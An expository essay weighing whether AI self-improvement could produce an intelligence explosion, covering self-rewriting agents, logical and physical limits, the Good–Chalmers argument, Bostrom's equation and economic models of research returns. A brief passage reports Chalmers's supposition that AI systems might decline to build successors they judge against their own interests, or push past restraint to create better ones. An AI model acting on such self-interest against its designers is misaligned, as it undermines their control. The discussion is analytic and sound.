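Zhang, Yuan and Zhang conjecture that only a system with such a structure can keep improving itself without human help. They also prove the narrower result that a finite, self-contained program able to turn itself deliberately into any other program must contain a complete description of itself and a way to interpret it. Current language models do not seem to meet this requirement. A model cannot read or change its own weights, which are far too large to fit in the text it can take in at once. Agents such as Gödel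 Agent rewrite their scaffolds but do not change the model.

The theorem shows that self-modifying programs exist, but not that their modifications improve them. The narrower result also assumes that the program is self-contained and can become anything at all, and an intelligence explosion requires neither. AlphaEvolve sped up the training of its own models without a description of itself, and the Darwin Gödel Machine tested its changes instead of predicting their effects. If the system improving itself is a whole laboratory, it already has a description of itself, because its people and programs can read and change the weights, training code and data. The argument is more convincing about what a single model cannot do alone. Growing gains across repeated swap tests, in a system without a complete description of itself, would be strong evidence against the conjecture.

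### Putting the model inside the loop

A scaffold can make a model more useful, but the model limits what the scaffold can achieve. Zhang, Hu and colleagues tested their original agent and their best one with different language models on SWE-bench. The scores are percentages of tasks solved:

| Language model | Original agent | Best agent after 80 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20.0 | 50.0 |
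| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0 | 59.5 |
| o3-mini | 23.0 | 33.0 |

Replacing Claude 3.5 with the newer Claude 3.7 left the original agent's score unchanged but raised the improved agent's score by nearly ten points. A loop that improved both the model and the scaffold might therefore gain more than separate loops would. The Self-Taught Optimizer also suggests this, since its loop improved performance with GPT-4 but reduced it with the weaker GPT-3.5.

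Changing the weights can also save computing power. A longer prompt or an extra round of checking uses more of it every time the system runs, while teaching a model the same lesson in training uses it only once. But training takes a lot of computing power, which is why Zhang, Hu and colleagues left it out. Their system tried 80 changes in two weeks, and it would have tried far fewer if each one had required training a new model.

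Small versions of the full loop exist. In one of the four swap tests that Chen and colleagues found, a model and its successor each tried to improve the same workflows, and the successor did better. Another study compared improvers from three successive rounds on the same starting model and also reported gains, although it did not state that their budgets were equal. These experiments are good evidence that a loop through the model can work at least to some degree, but neither study followed its improvers beyond three rounds.

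## Limits from logic, computation and physics

None of the experiments on self-improving systems ran long enough to show where the gains end. But some theorems and physical laws apply to every program and machine, including those nobody has built yet, and one of them might rule out a long run of improvements. Yampolskiy (2015) lists many such limits in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, though he leans towards expecting a singularity.

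### Programs that judge other programs

A self-improving system has to judge whether a rewritten program is better than the old one. Rice's theorem, which the logician Henry Rice proved in the early 1950s, rules out a general procedure for this. No procedure can correctly decide for every program whether its behavior has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do.

Such a procedure could also determine whether any given program will ever finish running, which Turing had proved impossible in 1936. Suppose a checker could always determine whether a program plays chess well. Take any program q, and write a new one that first runs q and then plays strong chess. The new program plays well if q finishes and never makes a move if it doesn't, so the checker would reveal whether q finishes.

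The theorem matters most for a system that searches blindly through all possible programs. Yampolskiy applied it to that case and accepted that programs written for a specific purpose avoid the problem. A self-improving system can also discard any program it cannot evaluate. The theorem concerns what programs do with unlimited time, so it does not rule out tests with a time limit. For example, running an agent for up to 100 hours is enough to find out whether it solves at least 60 of 100 given tasks with an hour for each, though not how it would do on other tasks.

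### Why a proof-based system cannot certify its equal

Some researchers want a guarantee that a system's successors will keep to its goals, which test scores can't give. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013) studies agents that approve building very similar agents, which do the same in turn. An agent might act only after proving, from a fixed set of axioms T, that the action is safe. It might then consider building a successor that follows the same rule with the same axioms.

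1. By reading the successor's code, the agent can prove that the successor will act only if T proves the action safe.
2. To approve the successor, the agent has to prove that the successor's actions really will be safe.
3. To get from the first statement to the second, it needs the principle that whatever T proves safe is safe. It needs this in general, because a cleverer successor will think of actions that the agent has not examined.
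4. By a theorem that the mathematician Martin Löb formulated in 1955, T can prove "if T proves P, then P is true" only when T can already prove P.

The agent can therefore use the principle only for actions that it could itself prove safe, one by one. If T included the principle for every statement, T would prove every statement, including 0 = 1.

Löb's proof uses a sentence L that means "if T proves L, then P is true". If T proves L, then T also proves that L has a proof, and combining the two gives a proof of P. This argument can be formalized in T, so T proves that if L has a proof, P has one too. Now suppose T proves that if P has a proof, P is true. Then T proves that if L has a proof, P is true. That statement is L, so T proves L, and therefore P.

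An agent can use a stronger set of axioms to justify trusting a weaker one, so each agent could give its successor slightly weaker axioms. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (Hibbard, 2014) describes the resulting chain, in which every generation reasons from a weaker theory than the last. If the first agent starts ten levels up, the levels run out after ten generations, and its descendants can no longer prove some things that it could.

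Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found technical ways round the obstacle. In one, each agent trusts its successor's proofs for one step fewer than its own, counting down from a number k that no agent in the chain knows. The chain can be arbitrarily long because k can be arbitrarily large, but it is unclear what k would mean to a real agent. Weaver (2013), in *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness*, proposed a formal system that can affirm its own soundness in a restricted sense, and suggested limiting which parts of its code a machine may rewrite. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) describes two logics of knowledge and belief that avoid the contradiction that arises in standard ones when agents reason about themselves.

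None of this prevents a system from improving by trial and error. Engineers have always built neural networks without proof that the next model would be better, and Hibbard noted that AI's recent success came after researchers moved from logic to statistical learning. But self-improvement without proof is less safe. If tests miss a harmful change in one rewrite out of 200, the chance of at least one such change in 300 rewrites is 78 per cent. Yampolskiy feared that errors too mild to show up in tests would accumulate like mutations until the system broke down or misjudged its own successors. Later tests may catch some of these errors, and a system that keeps its old versions can return to one. The theorems of Rice and Löb therefore give much stronger reason to doubt that an intelligence explosion could be guaranteed safe than to doubt that one could happen.

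### Yampolskiy's arguments against self-improvement

Yampolskiy also sketched a direct proof that deliberate self-improvement is impossible. Suppose a program that cannot solve a problem rewrites itself into a version that can. Rewriting itself and then running the new version is a way to solve the problem, so the original program could solve it after all, which is a contradiction. The argument works only if "can solve" means "can solve given unlimited time and memory". In that sense, a 1980s home computer can solve anything that a modern data centre can. But a program that would need a thousand years to solve a problem might spend a week writing another that solves it in a day, and an intelligence explosion would consist of gains like this.

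Yampolskiy also drew on Matt Mahoney's proof that the information in the nth version of a self-improving program grows no faster than the logarithm of n. The millionth version can be described by the first version and an instruction to run it for a million rounds, and the number 1,000,000 takes only 20 bits to write. Yampolskiy inferred that such a program could gain very little knowledge in practice. But this measure of information doesn't count the work needed to get from the description to the result. The rules of checkers fit on a page and determine perfect play, yet Jonathan Schaeffer and colleagues needed many years of computing to solve the game, a result they announced in 2007. The proof also applies only to a program that takes in nothing from outside, whereas a system that runs experiments gains information from the results.

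A system may be too complicated to understand itself. Yampolskiy calls this the Munchausen obstacle, after the baron who claimed to have pulled himself out of a swamp by his own hair. A squirrel cannot work out how its own brain operates, and each improvement to a system might add more complexity than understanding. This could stop a system that had to understand itself completely before it could redesign itself, but the Darwin Gödel Machine only had to test its changes.

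His list also includes the "procrastination paradox", in which a system may put off a change for ever if making it tomorrow would be just as beneficial. Giving the system a slight preference for earlier gains removes the problem.

Two years later, in *The Singularity May Be Near*, Yampolskiy (2017) responded to Walsh's objections and several of his own. He accepted that no amount of intelligence will solve an undecidable problem, such as predicting whether an arbitrary program will finish. But he argued that a superintelligence would not have to solve such problems, because there are plenty of solvable ones at every level of difficulty.

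### Tasks with a minimum cost

Some solvable problems require a proven minimum amount of computation. The most relevant case is multiplying matrices, or grids of numbers, because this makes up most of the computing in neural networks. The usual method for two grids with n rows and n columns takes n³ multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a method that takes about n^2.81 operations, and by 2024 researchers had lowered the exponent to about 2.371. Many expected the lowest achievable exponent to be 2. It can't be lower, because the answer has n² entries.

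AI settled the question in about two months. On 2 October 2026 OpenAI released a proof that an exponent of 9/4 is achievable. Several researchers soon found other proofs, and *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* (Shpilka, 2026) set out the result with an explicit method. On 24 November OpenAI released a proof that no method can do better, so the exponent is exactly 9/4. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) explained that the November paper also shows that, for every n, any method for multiplying n × n matrices needs at least n^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions, however many additions it uses.

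For n = 10,000, the usual method takes a trillion multiplications and this minimum is 500 million, so the proof allows up to a 2,000-fold reduction, though nobody may be able to achieve it. An exponent describes how the number of multiplications grows as matrices become larger without limit, and it ignores constant factors. A method that took a million times n^2.25 multiplications would need fewer than the usual one only for n above 100 million. A single matrix of that size has 10¹⁶ entries and would fill about 20 petabytes at two bytes per entry. Maier therefore expects no change in practical computing.

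The result rules out one route to runaway progress, in which AI systems keep finding general methods with lower exponents. They can still make each multiplication faster, by using less precise numbers or better chips, or train models that need fewer multiplications. AlphaEvolve's 23 per cent speed-up came from a better way of dividing a matrix multiplication into pieces and did not change the exponent.

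The day before the November matrix result, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of another lower bound, VP ≠ VNP, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). Under this bound, the number of additions and multiplications needed to compute the permanent of an n × n matrix grows faster than any fixed power of n. The permanent is a sum of products of the matrix's entries. The better-known determinant is the same sum with minus signs in front of half the products, but a standard method computes it in about n³ steps.

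P versus NP is the broader question of whether every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. It was still open in early December 2026, but most computer scientists expect the answer to be no. Yampolskiy argued in 2015 that, if so, people and machines will only ever find approximate solutions to some problems, and improvements will come from more hardware rather than higher intelligence. Extra hardware helps only slowly with the hardest problems. If adding one item to a problem doubles the computing needed, a thousandfold increase in computing allows about ten more items.

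But this kind of hardness concerns the worst case, meaning the most difficult examples of a problem. In 1988 Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest proved that deciding whether a network of three neurons can fit a set of examples perfectly is as hard as any problem in NP. Engineers later trained networks with billions of weights, because they needed good weights for the data they had, not perfect weights for any possible data. Better training methods contributed as well as better hardware, so Yampolskiy was wrong to credit hardware alone. A fast method that works on every problem in NP would be an enormous gain for a self-improving system, and a proof that P ≠ NP would rule it out. Such a proof would not stop a loop that proposes solutions and tests them. Problems in NP suit this loop well, because a system can quickly check a solution even if it could never have found it.

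### Energy, light and matter

Erasing one bit of information releases at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. This minimum, Landauer's limit, is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature. Present chips use far more. By Nvidia's specifications, its H100 chip of 2022 uses about 0.7 × 10⁻¹² joules for each 16-bit operation, over 200 million times the minimum for one bit. If an operation erases a thousand bits, efficiency could still improve more than 200,000-fold, or nearly 18 doublings, before reaching the limit. Machines that avoid erasing information could in principle use even less energy.

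The speed of light limits how quickly the parts of a machine can work together. A signal takes at least a microsecond to cross a data centre 300 metres wide, and about 40 milliseconds to cross a computer the size of the Earth. A larger machine can do more at once, but steps that involve the whole machine take longer.

Matter and energy are also finite. The Sun gives off about 20 trillion times as much power as humanity uses, which leaves room for 44 doublings. Ord points out that the galaxy has 200 billion stars, but that growth beyond the solar system would be "slow and cubic". If a civilisation spreads at a steady speed in all directions, the volume it occupies grows as the cube of time, which is slower than any exponential. After a thousand years, that volume would be growing by only 0.3 per cent a year.

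In *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity*, Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari used limits on power, cooling and data transfer to work out when a blow-up is impossible. In the simplest case, a facility with fixed limits on all three can carry out only a limited number of operations per second. If each unit of improvement takes at least a certain number of operations, capability can grow at most linearly. An operator could therefore cap power as a safety measure.

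The weak point is that minimum number of operations, because better software may keep lowering it. If each gain took half as many operations as the one before, infinitely many gains would require only a finite number of operations. Physics still rules out completing infinitely many rounds in a finite time, because every round has to change the state of something, and a finite amount of energy allows only so many changes a second. By Ord's theorem, a process with finitely many rounds and a finite gain in each cannot blow up. However, the physicist Seth Lloyd calculated in 2000 that a kilogram of matter could perform about 5 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second, a limit too high to noticeably slow an intelligence explosion.

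### How far above us the ceiling lies

Any ceiling on capability turns a hyperbola into an S-curve. In the earlier example, dA/dt = kA², A starts at 1 and reaches infinity after 1.44 years. Multiplying the right-hand side by (1 − A/K) makes A level off at K, as with bacteria in a dish. With a ceiling of 10, A reaches 5, half the ceiling, after 1.47 years. With a ceiling of a million, it reaches 500,000 about nine minutes after the original hyperbola reaches infinity. In this example, raising the ceiling lets A rise further but hardly changes when the steep rise comes.

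Almost everyone in the debate accepts that there is some limit, so they disagree mainly about how far above human ability it lies. Yampolskiy replied to Walsh that the limits may be too far away to affect what people would see. Hutter thought that the laws of physics would probably prevent a literal singularity, but that turning the planet into the best possible computer would come reasonably close to one.

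The physical limit on raw computing is very high. Hutter cited estimates that the human brain performs 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ operations a second, and it runs on about 20 watts. If each operation erased a thousand bits, Landauer's limit would allow roughly 700 to 7,000 times as many operations on the same power. A large data centre can also draw millions of times as much power as a brain.

Ability need not rise in proportion to computing power, and in some fields it has a low limit. Nobody can improve on perfect play in checkers. In a chaotic system such as the weather, small errors grow exponentially, so measurements a thousand times more precise extend a forecast only by the time an error takes to double about ten times.

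An explosion may also stop well below the physical limits. Ord suggests that the best possible silicon chip may fall far short of what physics allows, and the best possible neural network far short of the best possible algorithm. The available training data may lack knowledge that people cannot put into words. The first AI system in the chain may have a flaw that its successors cannot escape, so two explosions could end at different levels. Yampolskiy gives the example of a program that makes other programs faster. When applied to its own code, it might gain 20 per cent on the first pass, 3 per cent on the second, and nothing after a few more.

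Nobody has measured the upper limit for AI research. In mathematics, experts can work for decades without getting close to a limit. For example, they took 55 years to lower the matrix multiplication exponent from 2.81 to 2.371, and AI then reached the true value of 2.25 within weeks.

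## The argument for an intelligence explosion, premise by premise

A distant ceiling leaves room for an intelligence explosion but gives no reason to expect one. The usual reason is an argument that Good put into a few sentences in 1965 and that Chalmers worked out in detail in 2010. It has five premises:

1. AI systems will come to match the people who design them.
2. Designing AI is among the things those systems will do.
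3. A gain in intelligence brings a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems.
4. Each new system can repeat the step.
5. Nothing stops the process early.

The conclusion is that machines will soon leave human intelligence far behind. Good did not claim to know how this would happen. He expected the first ultraintelligent machine to contain "vast artificial neural circuitry", but wrote of the later ones, "who am I to guess what principles they will devise?" The argument does not require an answer, because it depends only on how skilled each designer is.

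Chalmers added a time limit and a condition to each step. He allowed centuries for AI to reach the human level, then decades for it to surpass the most intelligent human, and decades more for superintelligence. The condition is "absent defeaters", where a defeater is anything that keeps people or machines from using their ability to create intelligent systems, such as a war, a ban or a lack of interest.

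### How far the premises reach

In Chalmers's formal version, G is a system's score on some ability, and G′ is the highest G of any system it can design. Proportionality means that if one system's G is 10 per cent higher than another's, its G′ is at least 10 per cent higher too. Suppose people have a G of 1 and the best system they can build has a G of 1.1. That system's G is 10 per cent higher than people's, so the best system it can build has a G at least 10 per cent higher than 1.1, or 1.21. The next has a G of at least 1.331, and the nth has a G of at least 1.1^n, which passes 100 at the 49th system.

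This is growth by a fixed percentage per generation, and the five premises don't specify how long a generation takes. At two years each, 49 generations take 98 years. To make the process fast, Chalmers must also assume that the machines run on much faster hardware than brains. If each system also works twice as fast as its designer, as in Solomonoff's series, all 49 generations fit into four years.

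The argument also fails if proportionality does not hold at every step. Chalmers considered a case in which a 10 per cent gain in intelligence leads to a 5 per cent gain, then 2.5 per cent, and so on. Starting from 1, intelligence would rise to 1.10, 1.155, 1.184 and 1.199, but never reach 1.22. Walsh likewise described a system that improves itself infinitely many times without ever exceeding twice its original intelligence.

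Where such a series ends depends heavily on how fast the gains shrink. In the table, the first gain is always 10 per cent, and each later gain is a fixed share of the one before.

| Each gain as a share of the one before | First four gains (per cent) | Final level, if people are at 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10, 5, 2.5, 1.25 | 1.21 |
| 90% | 10, 9, 8.1, 7.3 | 2.65 |
| 95% | 10, 9.5, 9.0, 8.6 | 7.0 |
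| 98% | 10, 9.8, 9.6, 9.4 | about 130 |
| 99% | 10, 9.9, 9.8, 9.7 | about 17,000 |
| 100% | 10, 10, 10, 10 | no limit |

Diminishing returns alone do not refute the argument. If each gain is 98 per cent of the one before, the chain still passes a hundred times the human level, although it takes 144 generations instead of the 49 needed with constant gains. If each gain is 95 per cent of the one before, the chain levels off at seven times the human level. Anyone trying to tell the two cases apart at the third gain would have to distinguish an improvement of 9.6 per cent from one of 9.0 per cent.

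If the gains shrink like the harmonic series, from 10 per cent to 5 per cent, then about 3.3 per cent and so on, the level still rises without limit, but it takes about 620 generations to double.

### Matching the designers

Chalmers gave two main arguments that AI can reach the human level. The first is that the brain is a machine, so people should eventually be able to simulate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. The second is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who can plan, should be able to produce it faster. An opponent could answer that evolution needed extraordinary luck or a history too complicated to repeat. Chalmers measured intelligence only by behaviour, which avoided the dispute over whether a machine could really think.

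AI that reaches the human level will not necessarily go past it. To argue that it would, Chalmers relied on "extendible" methods, which people can easily improve to produce more intelligent systems. Ordinary human reproduction is not extendible, and neither is copying a brain in software, because beyond a certain point improving the copy only makes it more faithful to the original. He thought machine learning probably was extendible. Walsh objected in 2016 that progress in learning algorithms had been neither rapid nor easy, and that they often reach a limit on a task that no adjustment can raise. In the ten years since then, developers have kept getting more capable systems out of the same general method, which supports Chalmers's view.

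Walsh also asked why a runaway should begin at the human level. Human intelligence is one region on a spectrum that runs from cockroaches through mice to people, and advocates rarely say whether a machine has to surpass the average person or the smartest person who ever lived. Some reply that people are special because only they can build things that amplify their intellect. Walsh called this reply circular because it assumes that people are intelligent enough to start an explosion.

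Chalmers's argument, however, requires only that a system be better at designing AI than whoever designed it, so the human level need not be special. A system could meet that requirement while remaining worse than a child at other things, and Chalmers noted that the process could in principle start well below human intelligence overall. The charge of circularity is harder to answer, because nothing in the argument shows that people can build a system better than themselves at designing AI. The surest way to find out is to try to build one.

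### Designing AI as one task among others

For Good, the second premise was true by definition, because an ultraintelligent machine surpasses people at every intellectual activity. Real systems are better at some tasks than others, so the premise needs evidence. Walsh thought that people who talk of a singularity confuse the intelligence to do a task with the ability to improve that intelligence. His example was deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers. By 2016 it had greatly improved speech recognition, but a program that recognised speech better did nothing to improve deep learning. People had made every advance in the algorithms. People, too, find it much easier to get better at a particular task than to get better at learning.

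Later systems have weakened his example, but the distinction remains. Language models write software, which is a large part of building language models, and AlphaEvolve shortened the training of the Gemini models it runs on. In the MetaRSI experiment of September 2026, one updated improver outperformed its predecessor. But the work also includes choosing what to investigate, and the models were much weaker at that in METR's tests.

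Thorstad raised the related difficulty that greater general intelligence does not always bring greater design ability. Many of Alan Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was, yet far less able to design a computer. Chalmers could avoid this difficulty by letting G stand for programming ability alone, and he thought that its link to other abilities could be indirect. For example, a brilliant designer need not be happy but might be able to design systems that are.

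### Proportionality and the burden of proof

Chalmers called proportionality the most crucial assumption in the argument, but defended it in only a few lines. If anything, he wrote, a 10 per cent increase in intellectual ability would lead to breakthroughs that raised the next generation's ability by more than 10 per cent. He argued that the difference in ability between Turing and an average person was relatively small, yet Turing designed a computer while the average person designs nothing of importance. In 2012 Chalmers replied to 26 commentaries on his paper and expressed mild disappointment that none had concentrated on proportionality.

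In his paper, Thorstad pointed out that the Turing example covers only one favourable moment, the start of computing, when the easy discoveries had yet to be made. Sceptics can accept that proportionality held then but deny that it will hold through a long series of self-improvements. He also doubted that the gap between Turing and an average person was small, or that Turing's computers had any design ability. These criticisms are enough to reject the example as evidence for proportionality, but they don't show that proportionality is false.

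Thorstad relied on a burden of proof and on several reasons to expect slower growth, including that good ideas get harder to find. He thinks sustained acceleration, up to a point where machines exceed people as far as people exceed mice, is so unusual that it starts with a low probability, which a few suggestive considerations can't raise much. It is fair to demand strong evidence for that claim, but a smaller claim needs less. For several years of AI progress to happen in one, returns must be high over a much shorter stretch. Thorstad allows that falling research productivity may not seriously threaten work that goes only "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond current knowledge.

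His evidence that intelligence grows more slowly than its inputs is less convincing. The number of transistors on the best chips rose about 33-million-fold, from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, and hardly anyone would say that computers' intelligence had grown by that factor. In chess, Go, weather forecasting, protein folding and oil-reservoir modelling, exponential growth in computing power brought roughly linear gains. But chess and Go ratings are logarithmic, so a linear gain in rating is an exponential gain in the odds of winning. Chalmers had conceded that his own argument would fail on some scales, including perhaps a logarithmic one. A better test is whether each improvement, however it is measured, lets researchers make the next with less effort or in less time.

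### Bostrom's equation

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom replaced the chain of designers with a rate:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the design effort going into a system, weighted by its quality. Recalcitrance is the amount of that effort needed to gain one more unit of intelligence. The equation is therefore true by definition, so any prediction has to come from assumptions about how the two quantities change.

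Bostrom assumed that the system contributes effort in proportion to its intelligence, I, and that recalcitrance falls as 1/I. Thorstad reports that in this model intelligence doubles in 7.5 months and goes to infinity at 18. One can reproduce the figures by supposing that people alone were doubling the system's intelligence every 18 months, and that the system then starts to add its own effort, at first equal to theirs:

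dI/dt = kI(1 + I)

Here I starts at 1 and k is about 0.0385 a month. The 1 in brackets represents the people's effort, and the I beside it represents the system's. When I is large, this becomes the power law with a growth exponent p of 2.

The infinity comes from falling recalcitrance. If recalcitrance stays constant, the equation becomes dI/dt = k(1 + I). The system starts improving at the same rate, but after 18 months its intelligence has only tripled, and it keeps growing exponentially. If recalcitrance rises in proportion to I, intelligence has slightly more than doubled after 18 months and its growth is slowing towards a constant rate. The AI contributes to its own design in the same way in all three cases.

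Bostrom inferred from history that recalcitrance was falling. If the capacity of AI systems doubled every 18 months, roughly in line with Moore's law and software progress, while the effort behind it stayed about constant, each unit of progress must have become easier. Thorstad denies both conditions, because effort in chip research rose enormously and a doubling of transistors is not a doubling of intelligence. With these corrections, the same history points to rising recalcitrance.

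Bostrom also listed ways in which a new AI system might improve quickly. For example, its owners could run it on better hardware or let it absorb the contents of the Library of Congress. Thorstad found these plausible but expected them to bring quick, easy gains and then run out. He added that humanity already has the library and has gained only a limited amount from it. But no person has read more than a tiny fraction of the library, which weakens the comparison. His conclusion has held up better, since companies have trained language models on more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, and the models improved greatly without suddenly becoming superintelligent.

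### Chollet on minds and their surroundings

Chollet argued in a 2017 essay, *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*, that a mind is one part of a system that includes a body, an environment, other people and a culture. Improving the brain alone therefore cannot raise intelligence without limit, just as speeding up a conveyor belt cannot endlessly raise a factory's output. He also argued that no individual can build an AI more intelligent than a person. Civilization may manage it, with the help of books, computers and countless people, but in his view the resulting AI will be no more able than one person to build something more intelligent than itself.

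Yudkowsky answered the essay passage by passage in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). Chollet's most formal point was that general intelligence does not exist, because the "no free lunch" theorem shows that no problem-solving method does better than chance across all possible problems. Yudkowsky's counterexample was predicting the flips of a coin. After M heads and N tails, a rule named after the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace gives the next flip a probability of (M + 1)/(M + N + 2) of being heads, so four heads in a row make it 5/6. If every sequence of flips were equally likely, the rule would do no better than guessing. But its estimates will approach the true odds for a coin with any fixed bias, while a program that always assumes 73 per cent heads does well on only one kind of coin. People are more general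 than the rule, since they also notice repeating patterns that it misses. Our world has regularities, so the theorem does not stop one learner from being more general than another.

Chollet also observed that people with exceptional IQs do not solve all the great outstanding problems or take over the world. Yudkowsky replied that human brains all have nearly the same size and design, so the differences between them are little guide to what a far larger or million-times-faster machine could do. Even the cleverest chimpanzees do not build rockets, but that does not show that humans can't. A single system can also surpass what a civilization has learned, as the program AlphaGo Zero did in Go after three days of playing only against itself. But Go is a favourable case because its exact rules and clear winners let the program generate all the experience it needed, whereas AI researchers have to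 run experiments.

*The intelligence explosion revisited*, by Jebari and Lundborg (2018), distinguishes intelligence, the cognitive capacity of an individual, from "techne", a more general ability to solve problems, for example with technology. People reached the Moon with roughly the same brains as their Stone Age ancestors, which supports Chollet's view that much human ability lies outside the brain, but better brains could still make a difference.

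The main disagreement is over how much better or faster thinking would speed up AI research, and neither Chollet nor Yudkowsky had measurements to support his view. Chollet wrote that our brains were "never a significant bottleneck" in designing AI. Yudkowsky imagined researchers who think a thousand times faster but have only ordinary computers for their experiments, and guessed that they might make progress 50 times faster. At that rate, a year of progress would take about a week, even though 95 per cent of the extra thinking speed would be wasted.

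Chollet's best evidence was science, a self-improving system whose progress he considered linear even though the effort put into it kept growing. Yudkowsky objected that world output has grown exponentially. He broadly agreed about recent science, but blamed human bureaucracies for the slow progress and would not expect them to hamper a single unified agent. He may be right, but his explanation is as untested as Chollet's.

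### Intelligence as a society

Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) made a more recent challenge in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, published in *Science*. They call the idea that a single mind will improve itself to godlike intelligence "almost certainly wrong". They argue that it is unclear what a "human scale" would measure, because intelligence has many dimensions and human intelligence already belongs to groups. In their account, earlier intelligence explosions were social, and came from larger groups of primates, then language, then writing, law and bureaucracy. They consider the Sumerian system of grain accounts more intelligent than the scribe who kept them, in the sense that he did not understand what it did for the economy.

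They support this with experiments on reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering. In models such as DeepSeek-R1, those steps resemble a debate in which several perspectives question and correct each other. Amplifying this conversational pattern improved accuracy on hard problems, and training that rewards only correct answers makes the pattern more common. They therefore expect progress to come from societies of people and AI agents, growing "like a city".

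This changes what would explode more than it changes the argument. Chalmers's G can measure the design ability of a single program or of a laboratory of agents. Yudkowsky had already told Chollet that it matters little whether one agent or a hundred produce the result, if the whole behaves coherently. Evans and colleagues describe agents that copy themselves, divide a task and recombine the results. Such agents could even shorten each round of improvement. Their evidence about debate inside a single model also shows that one system can have some of the advantages of a group.

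The social view does bear on proportionality, because a society's ability depends on how well its members coordinate. A hundred times as many agents may be much less than a hundred times as productive. People would also limit the speed of any step that still needed them. Evans and colleagues say that humans remain in the loop, but this is partly a proposal about how to build institutions. A company could remove people from a step once the agents did it well enough.

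### Stopping early

Chalmers thought the most likely obstacles were motives rather than technical limits. People might choose not to build such systems. The systems might decline to create successors, either because their designers built them not to or because they judged that a successor would be against their interests. A single system that strongly valued creating better ones could overcome this reluctance if it came first, but if it came later, its rivals might restrain it.

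He also discussed a ban with cadets and staff at West Point, the American military academy. They generally agreed that the United States would not prevent the research, because a foreign power might then succeed first. A shortage of something the self-improvement loop needs could also stop it, regardless of what people want.

### Sixty years without an explosion

Another objection is that no intelligence explosion has happened. Good thought it "more probable than not" that somebody would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century (quoted in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good's*), but nobody did. In *Humanity in the Age of AI*, El Louadi (2025) concluded that after sixty years there were "exactly zero instances" of what Good described. El Louadi argued that experiments in self-improvement brought modest gains for a cycle or two and then levelled off, and that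 people had originated every major advance in AI architecture from 2023 to 2025. He added that progress had followed smooth curves, with no sign of a take-off.

The lack of an intelligence explosion so far counts against Good's timetable and the expectation that computers would run away as soon as they became useful. It is weak evidence about the later premises, because they concern what happens once machines match their designers, and no machine came close for nearly all of those sixty years.

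Some of El Louadi's claims have not held up. The statement that every such experiment levels off after a cycle or two was already too strong, because the Darwin Gödel Machine was still improving within its 80 rounds. The matrix multiplication proof of October 2026 shows that AI can originate basic algorithmic ideas. Although the proof isn't a new architecture for AI, it suggests that the situation in 2025, when humans authored every advance, was temporary.

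El Louadi also compared spending with results. Annual spending on research and development rose from $52 billion to a projected $250 billion, while the yearly gain on the MMLU exam fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025. The exam scores are poor evidence because no system can score above 100 per cent, so gains have to shrink near the top. The rise in spending is better evidence, at least against Bostrom's assumption that improvement gets easier as systems become more capable.

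Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (August 2026) reported that leading developers, who sell the technology, believed machines were beginning to accelerate their own evolution. El Louadi's central observation, that no system has shown sustained, open-ended self-improvement without people, still counts against that view. The published swap tests cover at most a few rounds, inside loops that people designed.

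### Which premises are empirical

Only a small part of the argument is a matter of logic. Bostrom's equation is true by definition, and if proportionality holds at every level, the chain continues by mathematical induction. Whether AI will match its designers is an empirical question, as is whether it will be able to do all of AI research, including choosing problems as well as programming.

Proportionality is also an empirical premise, and it has the least direct evidence. Testing it requires swap tests on several successive systems, because one large gain is compatible with every row of the table above. Assessing repetition requires the same measurements, plus the time each round takes. Whether anything stops the process early depends partly on supplies and experiments, and partly on what governments, companies and the systems themselves decide to do.

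## Whether each advance makes the next one easier or harder

Chalmers's premise of proportionality concerns a single designer and its successor. Economists ask a similar question about whole fields of research by comparing how fast results improve with how fast research effort grows. They usually find that progress gets harder. An intelligence explosion could still happen, because better AI software also increases the supply of artificial researchers. Progress would speed up only if this supply grew fast enough to make up for the added difficulty.

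### How research effort turns into progress

Most recent analyses start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995 to explain productivity growth in whole economies. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, apply it to AI:

dA/dt = A^(1−β)E^λ

Here A is the quality of AI software and E is the effective amount of research labour. In practice, researchers measure software quality as efficiency. If this year's methods match last year's performance with a third of the computing, A has tripled. Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate, which is easier to interpret:

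growth rate of A = E^λ/A^β

The exponent λ measures how much adding researchers speeds up progress. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. Economists usually expect it to be lower, because people working at the same time duplicate each other's efforts. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses 0.75 for research in general, which means that a hundred times the effort makes progress only about 30 times as fast. It also suggests that λ would be closer to 1 for AI, because every copy of an AI system is equally able, whereas a country that keeps hiring scientists eventually has to take less able ones.

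The exponent β measures how fast new ideas get harder to find. If β is 1, each doubling of A halves the growth rate unless research labour increases. Researchers tend to find the easy ideas first, and they can find each one only once. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives two examples from AI: removing duplicated text from training data, and correcting the balance between model size and the amount of training data. A developer who has done both has to look elsewhere for the next gain.

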